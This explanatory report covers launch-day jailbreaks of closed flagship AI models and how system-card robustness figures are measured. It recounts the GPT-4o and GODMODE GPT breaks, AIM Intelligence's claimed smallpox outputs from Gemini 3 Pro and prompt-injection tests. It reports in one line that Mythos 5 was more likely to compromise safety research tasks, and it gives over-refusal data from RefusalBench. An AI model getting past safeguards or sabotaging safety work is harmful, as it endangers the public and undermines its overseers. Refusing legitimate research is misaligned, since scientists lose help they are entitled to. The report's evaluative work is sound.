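# Launch-day jailbreaks of flagship closed AI models and the robustness figures in their system cards

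## What are system cards and launch-day jailbreaks?

A system card is an AI developer's report on how it tested a new model for safety and what the tests found. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish a flagship model's system card at about the same time as they release the model. Someone outside the company often announces a launch-day jailbreak (or launch-day break), meaning a jailbreak of the new model within hours or days of its release.

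The flagship models in this report are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer's app or programming interface and have no access to the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Outsiders can send inputs and read the responses, but only the developer can switch off a safeguard to see what difference it makes.

### System cards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, defines system cards as descriptions of the properties and risk profile of AI systems, and notes that the term now commonly refers to the reports companies produce about their own latest releases.

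"Model card" is the older term, and Google still uses it. Strictly, a model card covers only the model, while a system card also covers what the developer builds around it, such as filters, but in practice the two overlap. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a survey of such cards, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as publishers of system cards and counts Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" as a functional equivalent. *System Cards Go Hard*, a blog post by Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, traces the term "system card" to researchers at Meta. It says that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, was possibly the first product to have one, and that OpenAI began publishing them regularly with GPT-4 in March 2023.

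System cards vary a good deal in content. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an addendum to a longer card from May 2025, has sections on biological and other weapons risks, autonomous action, cyberattacks and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a loophole in it). Its section on third-party assessments is less than a page long. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, describes a 17-page model card with about two pages on safety evaluations, eight on the most severe risks and half a page on external testing. The same comparison includes a 22-page technical report with nothing on safety evaluations.

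The developer writes the card and decides which harmful requests to test, who or what judges the answers, and which results to publish. OpenAI describes its collection of cards, the *Deployment safety* page, as covering "the risks we measure". Outside testers contribute to some cards, but most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

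*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. These results depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that the public interface does not offer. Anthropic published the card in June 2026 for two versions of one underlying model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Simula found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards it read.

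Simula's reviewers did not test the models, so their finding is about what outsiders can verify and does not show that any figure is wrong. Anthropic did include unfavorable results in the card, such as a UK AI Safety Institute test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula complained that Anthropic gave such results little prominence beneath a reassuring headline.

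### The two layers of protection

The first layer is the model itself, which the developer trains to refuse dangerous requests. Whether it refuses depends on how the user frames the request. Kumari, in the newspaper introduction *Explained*, notes that safety training may not cover every framing, and that a prompt that fails once may succeed when the user modifies or repeats it.

The second layer consists of safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the main model, that screen requests and answers and can block them whatever the main model does. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design from Anthropic with one classifier on the input and another on the output. Both were trained on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" that separates harmful from permissible content. The output classifier screens the answer while the model is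 still producing it, and the input classifier blocks, among other things, attempts to get around the output classifier. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also distinguishes model-level from system-level measures.

A prompt that gets past the model's trained refusals may still be stopped by the output classifier. For example, an unusual prompt might get the model to begin a harmful answer, but if the classifier blocks that answer, the attacker gets nothing useful.

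Classifiers also cover only certain subjects. In a 2026 post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says its cyber classifiers should always block ransomware and other malicious software, but that fraud without a cyber element and cheating in video games are outside their scope. A prompt that gets a model to write explicit song lyrics may therefore get past its trained refusals without testing the classifiers that guard against weapons or cyberattacks.

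Anthropic used this distinction in June 2026, after a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken Fable 5. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the jailbreaker's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards. That reasoning is sound within limits, but Anthropic was deciding what counts as breaking safeguards it had built itself.

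A disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the separate classifier. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that users can sometimes jailbreak classifiers, so it adds further safeguards, such as analysing patterns of misuse afterwards. This layering of protections is known as defence in depth. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it suspected that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

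### The basic terms

The definitions use a harmless, invented example in which a developer has built a model that must never give away the ending of a novel. The judge, in the last row, is the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce content its safeguards exist to block | A user asks for a poem about the last chapter, and the poem gives the ending away |
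| Universal jailbreak | One method that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests | One form of words works for any novel the user names |
| Narrow jailbreak | A method that unblocks one specific behaviour and little else | A form of words works for *Emma* and for no other novel |
| Refusal rate | The share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model declines, or answers without harmful content, as the card in question defines it | The model keeps the ending back in 198 of 200 requests: 99 per cent |
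| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts that a judge rules to have produced harmful content | The judge finds the ending in 5 of 50 answers to disguised requests: 10 per cent |

Attack success rates can show how much the second layer adds. Kumari cites a test in which Anthropic ran 10,000 jailbreak prompts and reported that its classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, or about 440 successful prompts.

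"Universal" causes the most trouble as a term because people set different thresholds for it. Anthropic uses it for a method that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* also requires the method to work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well leading models resist attack, counts a jailbreak as universal when its attack success rate exceeds 75 per cent in at least one area of misuse.

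The same method can meet one of these definitions and not another. A method that succeeds nine times in ten, but only on cyberattack requests, meets the leaderboard's threshold but arguably not AI Frontiers' wording. A method that works one time in five on every subject falls below the threshold, though an attacker willing to keep trying could still use it.

### Who breaks the models, and what they gain

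Community jailbreakers are independent enthusiasts who post their results on social media and swap techniques in online groups. The best known uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, formerly Pliny the Prompter. On 13 May 2024, Pliny posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after the model's debut. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the jailbreak and interviewed Pliny about the motives behind it.

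"I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," Pliny said, and called each new jailbreak "a personal victory" over the developers' researchers and resources. Pliny also hoped the jailbreaks would persuade people that "guardrails and content filters are relatively fruitless endeavors", and that removing them would allow more humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis. Asked about the risk of legal action or a ban by the developers, Pliny said of public jailbreaking that "in a way we're helping do their job for them".

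That is one person's account of their own motives from 2024, and other jailbreakers may have other reasons, but it explains why speed and publicity matter. A quick break is a better victory than a slow one, and it serves as an argument against guardrails while the new model is still in the news. It also earns standing in a community whose early members, by Pliny's account, set each other challenges. Money may be another motive. Pliny was then doing contract work that included some red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it), though the interview does not establish that the public breaks led to the contracts.

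Security firms have a more obvious interest, since they sell testing, protection or both. One example is Mindgard, a British company that specialises in AI security testing, although the models it tested in this case came from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and were not closed flagships. Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* reports that Mindgard found jailbreaks could get two Moonshot models to produce instructions related to biological weapons and contract killings. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later. Moonshot then opened an internal investigation.

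For a firm like this, a published break advertises its skill and shows potential customers why they might need its services. A break announced in the week of a release, when customers are deciding whether to adopt the model, is probably more effective for both purposes than one announced months later. The commercial motive does not make a finding false, and developers also have a motive to publish high refusal rates. Some firms try to address concerns about their motives. Gray Swan, the start-up behind the tracker that iAfrica covered, says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

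Jailbreakers and developers also count different things as a success. Pliny named leaking system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as one of their strongest skills. Anthropic puts such leaks out of scope and publishes its system prompts. A jailbreaker needs only one success to make an announcement and has little reason to record failed attempts.

On the day a model is released, its system card may report a refusal rate close to 100 per cent while a post on social media shows it answering a request that it should have declined. The two claims seem hard to reconcile, and some commentators treat the jailbreak as decisive. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described Fable 5 as the "supposed safe version" of a more dangerous model and declared its restriction bypassed. The discrepancy extends beyond a few products. MLCommons,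 which runs a public benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks, tested 39 models and found none that scored as well under attack as on its ordinary safety rating.

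## What do the robustness figures in system cards measure?

A robustness figure in a system card is usually the share of judged test answers that passed. Its meaning depends on the requests in the test, the version of the product that answered them and what the judge counted as a pass. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their tests, so two scores of 98 per cent can come from very different tests.

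Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that a score becomes consequential when a developer uses it in a system card to support a claim about risk or release. To interpret the score properly, readers have to separate it from that claim and ask what the developer counted.

The most recent flagship cards date from the autumn of 2026. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and its *Announcements* page lists the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under 9 November. Google has a card for Gemini 4 Argon, and a November post on its blog, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026), introduced Gemini 4 Carbon as its most powerful model.

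### Safe answers on hard prompts

To compute the simplest metric, the developer collects requests that break its usage policy and gives each one to the model. A judge then checks each answer against the policy, and the developer reports the share that passed.

Anthropic calls this share the harmless response rate. In the single-turn version of the test, the judge looks at one answer to one message. Anthropic reported an overall rate of 98.76 per cent, give or take 0.29 points, for Claude Opus 4.1, its flagship of August 2025. The requests were all in English and covered many areas of the usage policy. The model scored 98.45 per cent in standard mode and 99.06 per cent in the mode where it reasons at length before answering.

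If the margins are ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals, the test covered about 2,800 answers in each mode, or 5,500 in all, of which roughly 70 were harmful. The margins account only for chance in drawing prompts from the same pool, not for a new kind of prompt from someone trying to get round the refusals.

Later Anthropic figures are hard to compare directly. *Section 8*, hugobowne's summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (the forerunner of Mythos 5), gives an overall rate of 97.84 per cent, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had changed the test in the meantime, adding a category for illegal and controlled substances, separating suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merging two child-safety tests into one. Unless Anthropic reran the older model on the changed test, these changes may account for part of the drop.

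The same model can also refuse harmful requests at different rates depending on how people access it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. This was true both in single-turn tests and in conversations with several rounds.

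For the 5.1 generation, Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, with mixed results compared to Mythos 5. These tests indicate how the model itself behaves, but they do not cover the stricter classifiers on Fable 5.1, the general-use version.

OpenAI used to report a similar rate on a collection it called the Standard set. By GPT-5's release in 2025, OpenAI considered that set "relatively saturated", meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that they no longer showed whether a new model was safer than the previous one. OpenAI replaced it with the Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations modelled on challenging examples from real use. The conversations are in several languages, and most have many rounds.

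For GPT-5.2, OpenAI called the metric "not_unsafe". In the GPT-6 Astra card it uses "safe completion rate", meaning the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's safety policies. A model can pass without refusing, for example by answering a dangerous question with harmless general information.

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A score of 90 per cent would mean that the model failed a tenth of these difficult cases, not that a tenth of all harmful requests get through. A lower headline score in a newer card may only reflect a harder test.

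OpenAI runs these benchmarks without system-level safeguards such as classifiers, so the results measure the model alone. Some other tests in the Astra card include added protections. Tests for users under 18 include the protections for that age group, and OpenAI ran its conversations about self-harm and violence with an extra safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

### Jailbreak tests

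A jailbreak test adds an attacker who tries to get past the model's refusals. OpenAI reports a static test and a multi-turn test for GPT-6 Astra, and it ran both on the main model without the classifiers it uses in production. OpenAI describes the results as covering one layer of its protections.

The static test uses a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. The prompts were written by OpenAI's attacker models, AI systems trained to find jailbreaks, which were instructed to break earlier GPT models. The result is the share of attacks in which the tested model refused to give unsafe help, with a 95 per cent confidence interval. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra and lower ones for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol.

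That comparison somewhat favours Astra. Prompts designed to beat the older models are bound to be hard for those models, and a newer model with different weaknesses would do better on them even if it were no stronger overall. As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts in each evaluation from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the attacks, but Astra still has the advantage of facing prompts aimed at other models.

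*Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post from OpenAI, reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If OpenAI assembled these prompts in the same way as the static set, some of the gap will come from the choice of prompts. In the product, the requests that Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve, would still have to get past the classifiers.

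The multi-turn test replaces the fixed prompts with attackers that adapt to the model's answers. OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming and kept them out of Astra's training. It reports the "defender success rate" for a given number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Suppose attackers make ten attempts at each of 100 harmful goals and get one harmful answer for each of five goals. The model has responded safely in 995 of 1,000 attempts, or 99.5 per cent. Its defender success rate at a budget of ten attempts is only 95 per cent, because one harmful answer makes the whole goal count as a failure. OpenAI plots this rate against the attempt budget and reports an improvement over earlier models.

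The highest figures in this part of the Astra card concern prompt injection rather than users asking for harmful content. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for someone else, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. Astra scored 99.99 per cent in a test of whether users could override higher-priority instructions from OpenAI or a software developer. The indirect injection figure is an average over single queries, so it does not show how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

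Progress on these tests can also reverse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". The blogger thinks this partly solved the problem. A figure for GPT-6 Astra is therefore a poor guide to the models that replaced it.

Anthropic also writes in the 5.1 card, without giving a percentage, that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". The strength of that claim depends on how many people searched, for how long and with what skills, and on where Anthropic sets the threshold for critical severity.

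### StrongREJECT

StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark from 2024, grades how useful a jailbroken answer is. It is meant to distinguish jailbreaks that produce real help from those that get the model to comply but yield something vague or wrong. Counting refusals alone would not show this difference.

The judge records whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is. The two ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is:

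score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not, so a refusal always scores 0. The invented model from the previous section must not give away the ending of a novel. If it describes the final scene in full and convincing detail, the attack scores 1. If it says only that things end well for the heroine, the judge might rate the answer 2 for specificity and 4 for persuasiveness. These ratings are converted to 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is their average, 0.5.

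OpenAI has used the name for a different measurement. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI describes an adaptation that inserts a known jailbreak into a prompt from its tests of disallowed content and runs the answer through its usual policy graders. The score is the share of answers that do not break the policy. The adaptation omits the original's ratings for detail and persuasiveness, and a high score means a safe model, whereas in the original it means a successful attack.

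OpenAI also removed examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This can lower the score substantially. Suppose a set has 300 prompts, every model handles 200 of them safely, and the new model handles 90 of the other 100 safely. With the same answers, the new model scores 96.7 per cent on the full set and 90 per cent on the filtered one.

On the filtered test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than its predecessor and GPT-5.2 Instant did worse. It attributed some of the Instant model's errors to the graders. Both scores measure a different quantity from the StrongREJECT results in academic papers.

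### Change against the previous model

Google's model cards from 2025 instead reported how much each safety metric had changed since an earlier Gemini model. These figures do not show the metric's level. An improvement of two percentage points could be from 97 to 99 per cent or from 60 to 62 per cent. Readers also cannot add up the changes over several generations unless Google kept the test the same.

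Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of essential information on Gemini models, including limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. This broad description lets Google choose how to report safety performance.

Anthropic also makes relative claims in its announcements. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (Goel) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 resists misuse in biology and cybersecurity as well as Fable 5.1 did and blocks fewer harmless requests. How much these comparisons tell readers depends on what is known about Fable 5.1.

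### The figures side by side

The table brings together the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. Where a developer's claim is a comparison, the last column gives the comparison.

| Test | Prompts and setting | What counts as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Production Benchmarks (OpenAI) | Difficult conversations modelled on real use; no classifiers | The response and actions do not break OpenAI's policies | On par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
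| GPT-6 Astra, static jailbreaks (OpenAI) | Fixed prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models; no classifiers | The model refuses to give unsafe help | Higher than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra, multi-turn jailbreaks (OpenAI) | Attackers that adapt over several rounds, from internal red-teaming; no classifiers | No unsafe help in any attempt within the budget | Higher than earlier models |
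| GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks (OpenAI) | OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak evaluations | The model refuses the request | 91.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 59%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect prompt injection (OpenAI) | Automated attacks placed in third-party content | The model resists the attack, averaged per query | 99.79% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, harmful requests (Anthropic) | Single-turn requests in English; both thinking modes | The answer is harmless | 98.76% (± 0.29) |
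| Claude Mythos Preview, harmful requests (hugobowne) | Single-turn requests; categories changed since earlier cards | The answer is harmless | 97.84% |

Each result supports a narrow sentence:

- On Anthropic's single-turn harmful requests in English, 98.76 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's answers were harmless.
- On the changed set of single-turn requests, 97.84 per cent of Mythos Preview's answers were harmless.
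- On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests.
- Without classifiers, Astra refused a larger share of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts than two earlier models that the prompts were written to beat.
- Against OpenAI's adaptive attackers, and again without classifiers, Astra held out more often than earlier models did.
- On OpenAI's difficult conversations, Astra broke the company's policies no more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.
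- On OpenAI's automated indirect injections, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks on average.

No one can infer from these sentences that Astra resists 91.5 per cent of jailbreaks, because no one has a list of all possible jailbreaks from which to draw a fair sample. The figure also comes from one subject, and OpenAI chose the prompts.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate on harmful requests does not measure how often a model turns away legitimate ones, so a useless model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Developers also measure these mistaken refusals. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

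Outside researchers have compared models on the same prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 with 141 prompts on computational protein design. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent across the models.

The prompts come in 47 groups of three, and within each group only the target protein changes. One version concerns an ordinary human protein, and another concerns a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The "dual-use" version, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful applications, concerns a toxin or an organism under the tightest controls. If a model answers the harmless version but refuses the dual-use one, the target must be the reason.

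The researchers gave each model every prompt five times, with one short system prompt telling it to be a helpful research assistant. Three AI models from other companies judged the answers, and the researchers used the most common verdict, or the most restrictive one when all three disagreed. For an Nvidia model added to the test late, they used only two judges, one from the original panel and a Llama model from Meta, because the original panel included an Nvidia model.

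These are mostly requests that a working scientist might make, so a rate of 94.6 per cent is not a good robustness score as system cards use the term. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and treat excessive refusal as an obstacle to research. Their benchmark still shows how little we can learn about a model's judgement from its overall rate.

They measured judgement with Youden's J, which is the share of risky prompts that a model refuses plus the share of harmless prompts that it answers, minus one. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly scores 1. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 per cent lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at spotting the dual-use prompts.

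A yes-or-no count also misses partial help. At the dual-use level, nine of 18 models sometimes added warnings or reservations and then helped anyway. Depending on the judge's instructions, such an answer can count as a refusal, a safe response or a failure. Weidener and colleagues also included 15 control prompts that any model should refuse, and three models did not refuse them.

The wording of the system prompt can change a model's refusal rate considerably. The researchers tried four other wordings with five models on 36 of the prompts. The refusal rates of the Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the other models by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A reported refusal rate is therefore incomplete without the system prompt used in the test.

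The Anthropic result may reflect the service more than the model. Of the strict refusals through Anthropic's interface, 99.8 per cent had the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues think they came from a small set of standard refusals rather than from the model's reasoning about each case. Outsiders who test a commercial service measure everything between them and the model, whereas OpenAI's jailbreak tests on Astra deliberately leave out the outer layers. The two kinds of test can therefore give different refusal rates for the same model.

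### When the cards appear

A system card can be compared with a launch-day jailbreak only if the card is out by then. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on the day it announced the release. The GPT-4o card is dated 8 August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch on 13 May, so there was no card when Pliny announced a jailbreak within hours of the launch.

Google was also late to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. On 2 April 2025, after the model became available, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested it before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one. It had done so by 9 May, when it last updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), and it planned to publish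 a detailed technical report after the general release.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the date of each card's latest update, so it doesn't show when a card first appeared. It gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a card existed at least seven weeks earlier. For Gemini 4 Argon it gives 13 October 2026, but Google had introduced the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). The card may have been available from the start, or Google may have published it two weeks later.

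Cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September, and one revision corrected scores on a health test that OpenAI had run with the wrong configuration. Anyone who quotes a figure should therefore note the date of the card version.

The models also change after release. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison values for older models may reflect later versions and may differ from those published at launch. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol in a September card may therefore describe a somewhat different model from the one jailbreakers attacked on release day.

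## Which flagship models were broken soon after release, and how good is the evidence?

Outsiders have publicly claimed to have broken at least five closed flagship models within about two weeks of release: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. The evidence varies widely. Pliny publicly posted the GPT-4o prompt, so anyone could try it. AIM Intelligence, a security firm in Seoul, announced its breaks of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 without publishing the prompts. Nobody appears to have published a dated claim of breaking GPT-6 Astra at its launch.

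### The dated record

The times in the table run from the model's release to the public claim. They do not measure how long the attack took.

| Model | Released | Who claimed the break | Time until the claim | What they showed | What the developer had reported | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Pliny | 4 hours | A prompt that anyone could try | Nothing yet: the system card came in August | Patched the prompt |
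| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Pliny, with "GODMODE GPT" | 16 days | A working chatbot on ChatGPT's own site | Nothing yet | Removed it within hours |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | NeuralTrust | First day | An account of the attack | Near-maximum scores on its older refusal test | None known |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | AIM Intelligence | 14 days at most | Descriptions of the answers | Changes since an earlier Gemini model | None known |
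| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AIM Intelligence | About 5 days | Descriptions of the answers | About 99.2% harmless answers to single requests | None known |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | A well-known jailbreaker | Days | Posts on social media | Strong safeguards for general use | Disputed that the posts showed a jailbreak of its safety systems |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Nobody known | – | – | 91.5% refusals in cyber jailbreak tests | – |
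| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and later flagships | September to November 2026 | Nobody known, but the record is incomplete | – | – | Varies | – |

The 99.2 per cent figure for Opus 4.6 is calculated from the comparison with Mythos Preview in hugobowne's summary, so the changes to Anthropic's test may affect it.

The table is incomplete, and a model missing from it may still have been broken. Developers released many other flagships in these years, and community jailbreakers usually post on social media, where a claim can disappear or go unreported.

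*Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that researchers at NeuralTrust, an AI security firm, had broken GPT-5. The claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 led to a public argument with Anthropic over what counts as a jailbreak.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is not in the table because its weights are open. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing, and OpenAI cannot patch copies that people already have. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, estimated in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

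### What each kind of evidence can show

A screenshot of a harmful answer is weak evidence. It suggests that a model produced the text once, but it can be edited and doesn't show how many attempts failed first. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reproduces an image of a jailbreaker getting past the biology safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6. The image supports GNET's general point that skilled attackers can get past even strict safeguards. Only a biologist could judge whether the answer was correct, and therefore whether it would help anyone cause harm.

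A published prompt is better evidence because other people can run it and count how often the model answers. This test is reliable only until the developer changes the model or its filters, so a prompt that fails a month later may still have worked on release day.

Vendors provide numerical scores, but they choose the attacks and the scale. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models, rates a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro as "Low Risk", with a figure of 2.6 per cent over 14 vulnerabilities. It sorts these into five groups and gives each group an average rating. Taken together, those ratings average 2.5 on a scale that runs to 10, so the 2.6 per cent must come from some further calculation and is not the chance that an attack will succeed.

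AIM Intelligence claimed to have broken this same model in five minutes. Both results can be right, because 0DIN appears to try attacks from its own catalogue, while AIM's researchers could invent new ones and needed only one that worked.

Tests in which an outside research group puts the same requests to several models are stronger evidence still. In *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in February 2026 on whether recent models would write persuasive material on extreme topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak. Such an answer from Gemini 3 Pro, posted as a "break", would not show that anyone had bypassed a safeguard, because the model was not refusing these requests.

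The best evidence would be a second team repeating the test and getting the same result, but none appears to have published such a result for the GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 claims.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft framework from the Frontier Model Forum that scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures, including how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. The scores rate how serious a jailbreak is, so someone still has to confirm first that a claimed one works.

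### GPT-4o: one prompt and one custom chatbot

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 am Pacific time on Monday 13 May 2024. Pliny posted a prompt on X at 2:29 pm the same day. VentureBeat reported that anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it.

With the prompt in place, ChatGPT would write explicit lyrics and try to diagnose a patient from an uploaded X-ray. OpenAI restricted both, but they are far less dangerous than weapons instructions.

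The better-known episode came on Wednesday 29 May, 16 days after the launch, when Pliny released "GODMODE GPT". It was a "custom GPT", a chatbot that users can make and share by writing standing instructions in ChatGPT's editor. Pliny's instructions got GPT-4o past its restrictions, and the chatbot was published on OpenAI's own site. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*, it would swear, explain how to "jailbreak" a car and give instructions for making napalm.

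OpenAI took the chatbot down after a few hours, once it had spread on X and the news site Futurism had covered it. Visitors could use it without copying a prompt or knowing anything about jailbreaking, which probably explains both the attention and the quick removal.

Pliny's launch-day prompt and the later release of GODMODE GPT were separate events, though people often conflate them. The four-hour figure refers to the prompt, while the napalm instructions came from the chatbot. OpenAI's response also differed, since deleting a custom GPT removes one page from one website, whereas patching a prompt means changing the model or the filters around it.

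Pliny told VentureBeat, "To my knowledge, none of my jailbreaks have ever been fully patched," and said that a supposedly patched prompt would work again after a few retries or a couple of changed words. Nobody outside has checked this systematically. If Pliny is right, OpenAI blocked particular wording and left the underlying weakness in place.

Later accounts have made the launch-day break sound far more dangerous than VentureBeat reported. In *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, apurvns writes that Pliny extracted "nuclear weapon plans, meth recipes, and restricted medical advice" from GPT-4o in those four hours, and cites VentureBeat. The VentureBeat article does not mention nuclear weapons, and it mentions meth only as something Pliny's earlier jailbreaks had drawn out of other models. Only the medical advice matches what VentureBeat reported about GPT-4o.

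The GPT-4o case is the best documented of those covered here. The exact times of the launch and the jailbreak post are known, the public could test the prompt, and a reporter described the results.

### Gemini 3 Pro: four articles and one source

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. By 2 December, Android Magazine (2025) had reported that AIM Intelligence broke the model's security in five minutes. The researchers then asked it how to make the smallpox virus, and it gave detailed procedures that they described as "practical".

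Android Authority listed sarin and explosives among the other subjects and said that the team had also got the model to produce a slide deck mocking its own failure. Both outlets credited a South Korean daily, the Maeil Business Newspaper. In India, Business Today ran the story on 5 December as *Gemini 3 gets jailbroken in minutes, teaches how to make smallpox virus* (2025). Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro raises safety questions as researchers say they bypassed* was more cautious. It noted that AIM had published neither the prompts nor the full results, so nobody could fully verify the claim.

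All four articles depend on AIM's own account, so they provide less support than four independent reports would. Android Authority gives the slide deck's title as "Excused Stupid Gemini 3", while AIM's later English announcement gives it as "Jailbroken Fool Gemini 3". These are probably two translations of one Korean title, which suggests that some of the English-language reporters never saw the deck.

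The five minutes cover only the attack itself, not the time the firm had already spent learning to attack other models or the time between the model's release and the attack. The phrase "jailbroken in minutes" beside a new model's name could easily mislead readers on both points.

AIM had a good reason to withhold its prompts, since publishing a working method for getting smallpox instructions is dangerous. But it could have shown the evidence privately to Google or a government institute and asked them to confirm the result. Without that confirmation, the claim depends on AIM's own account.

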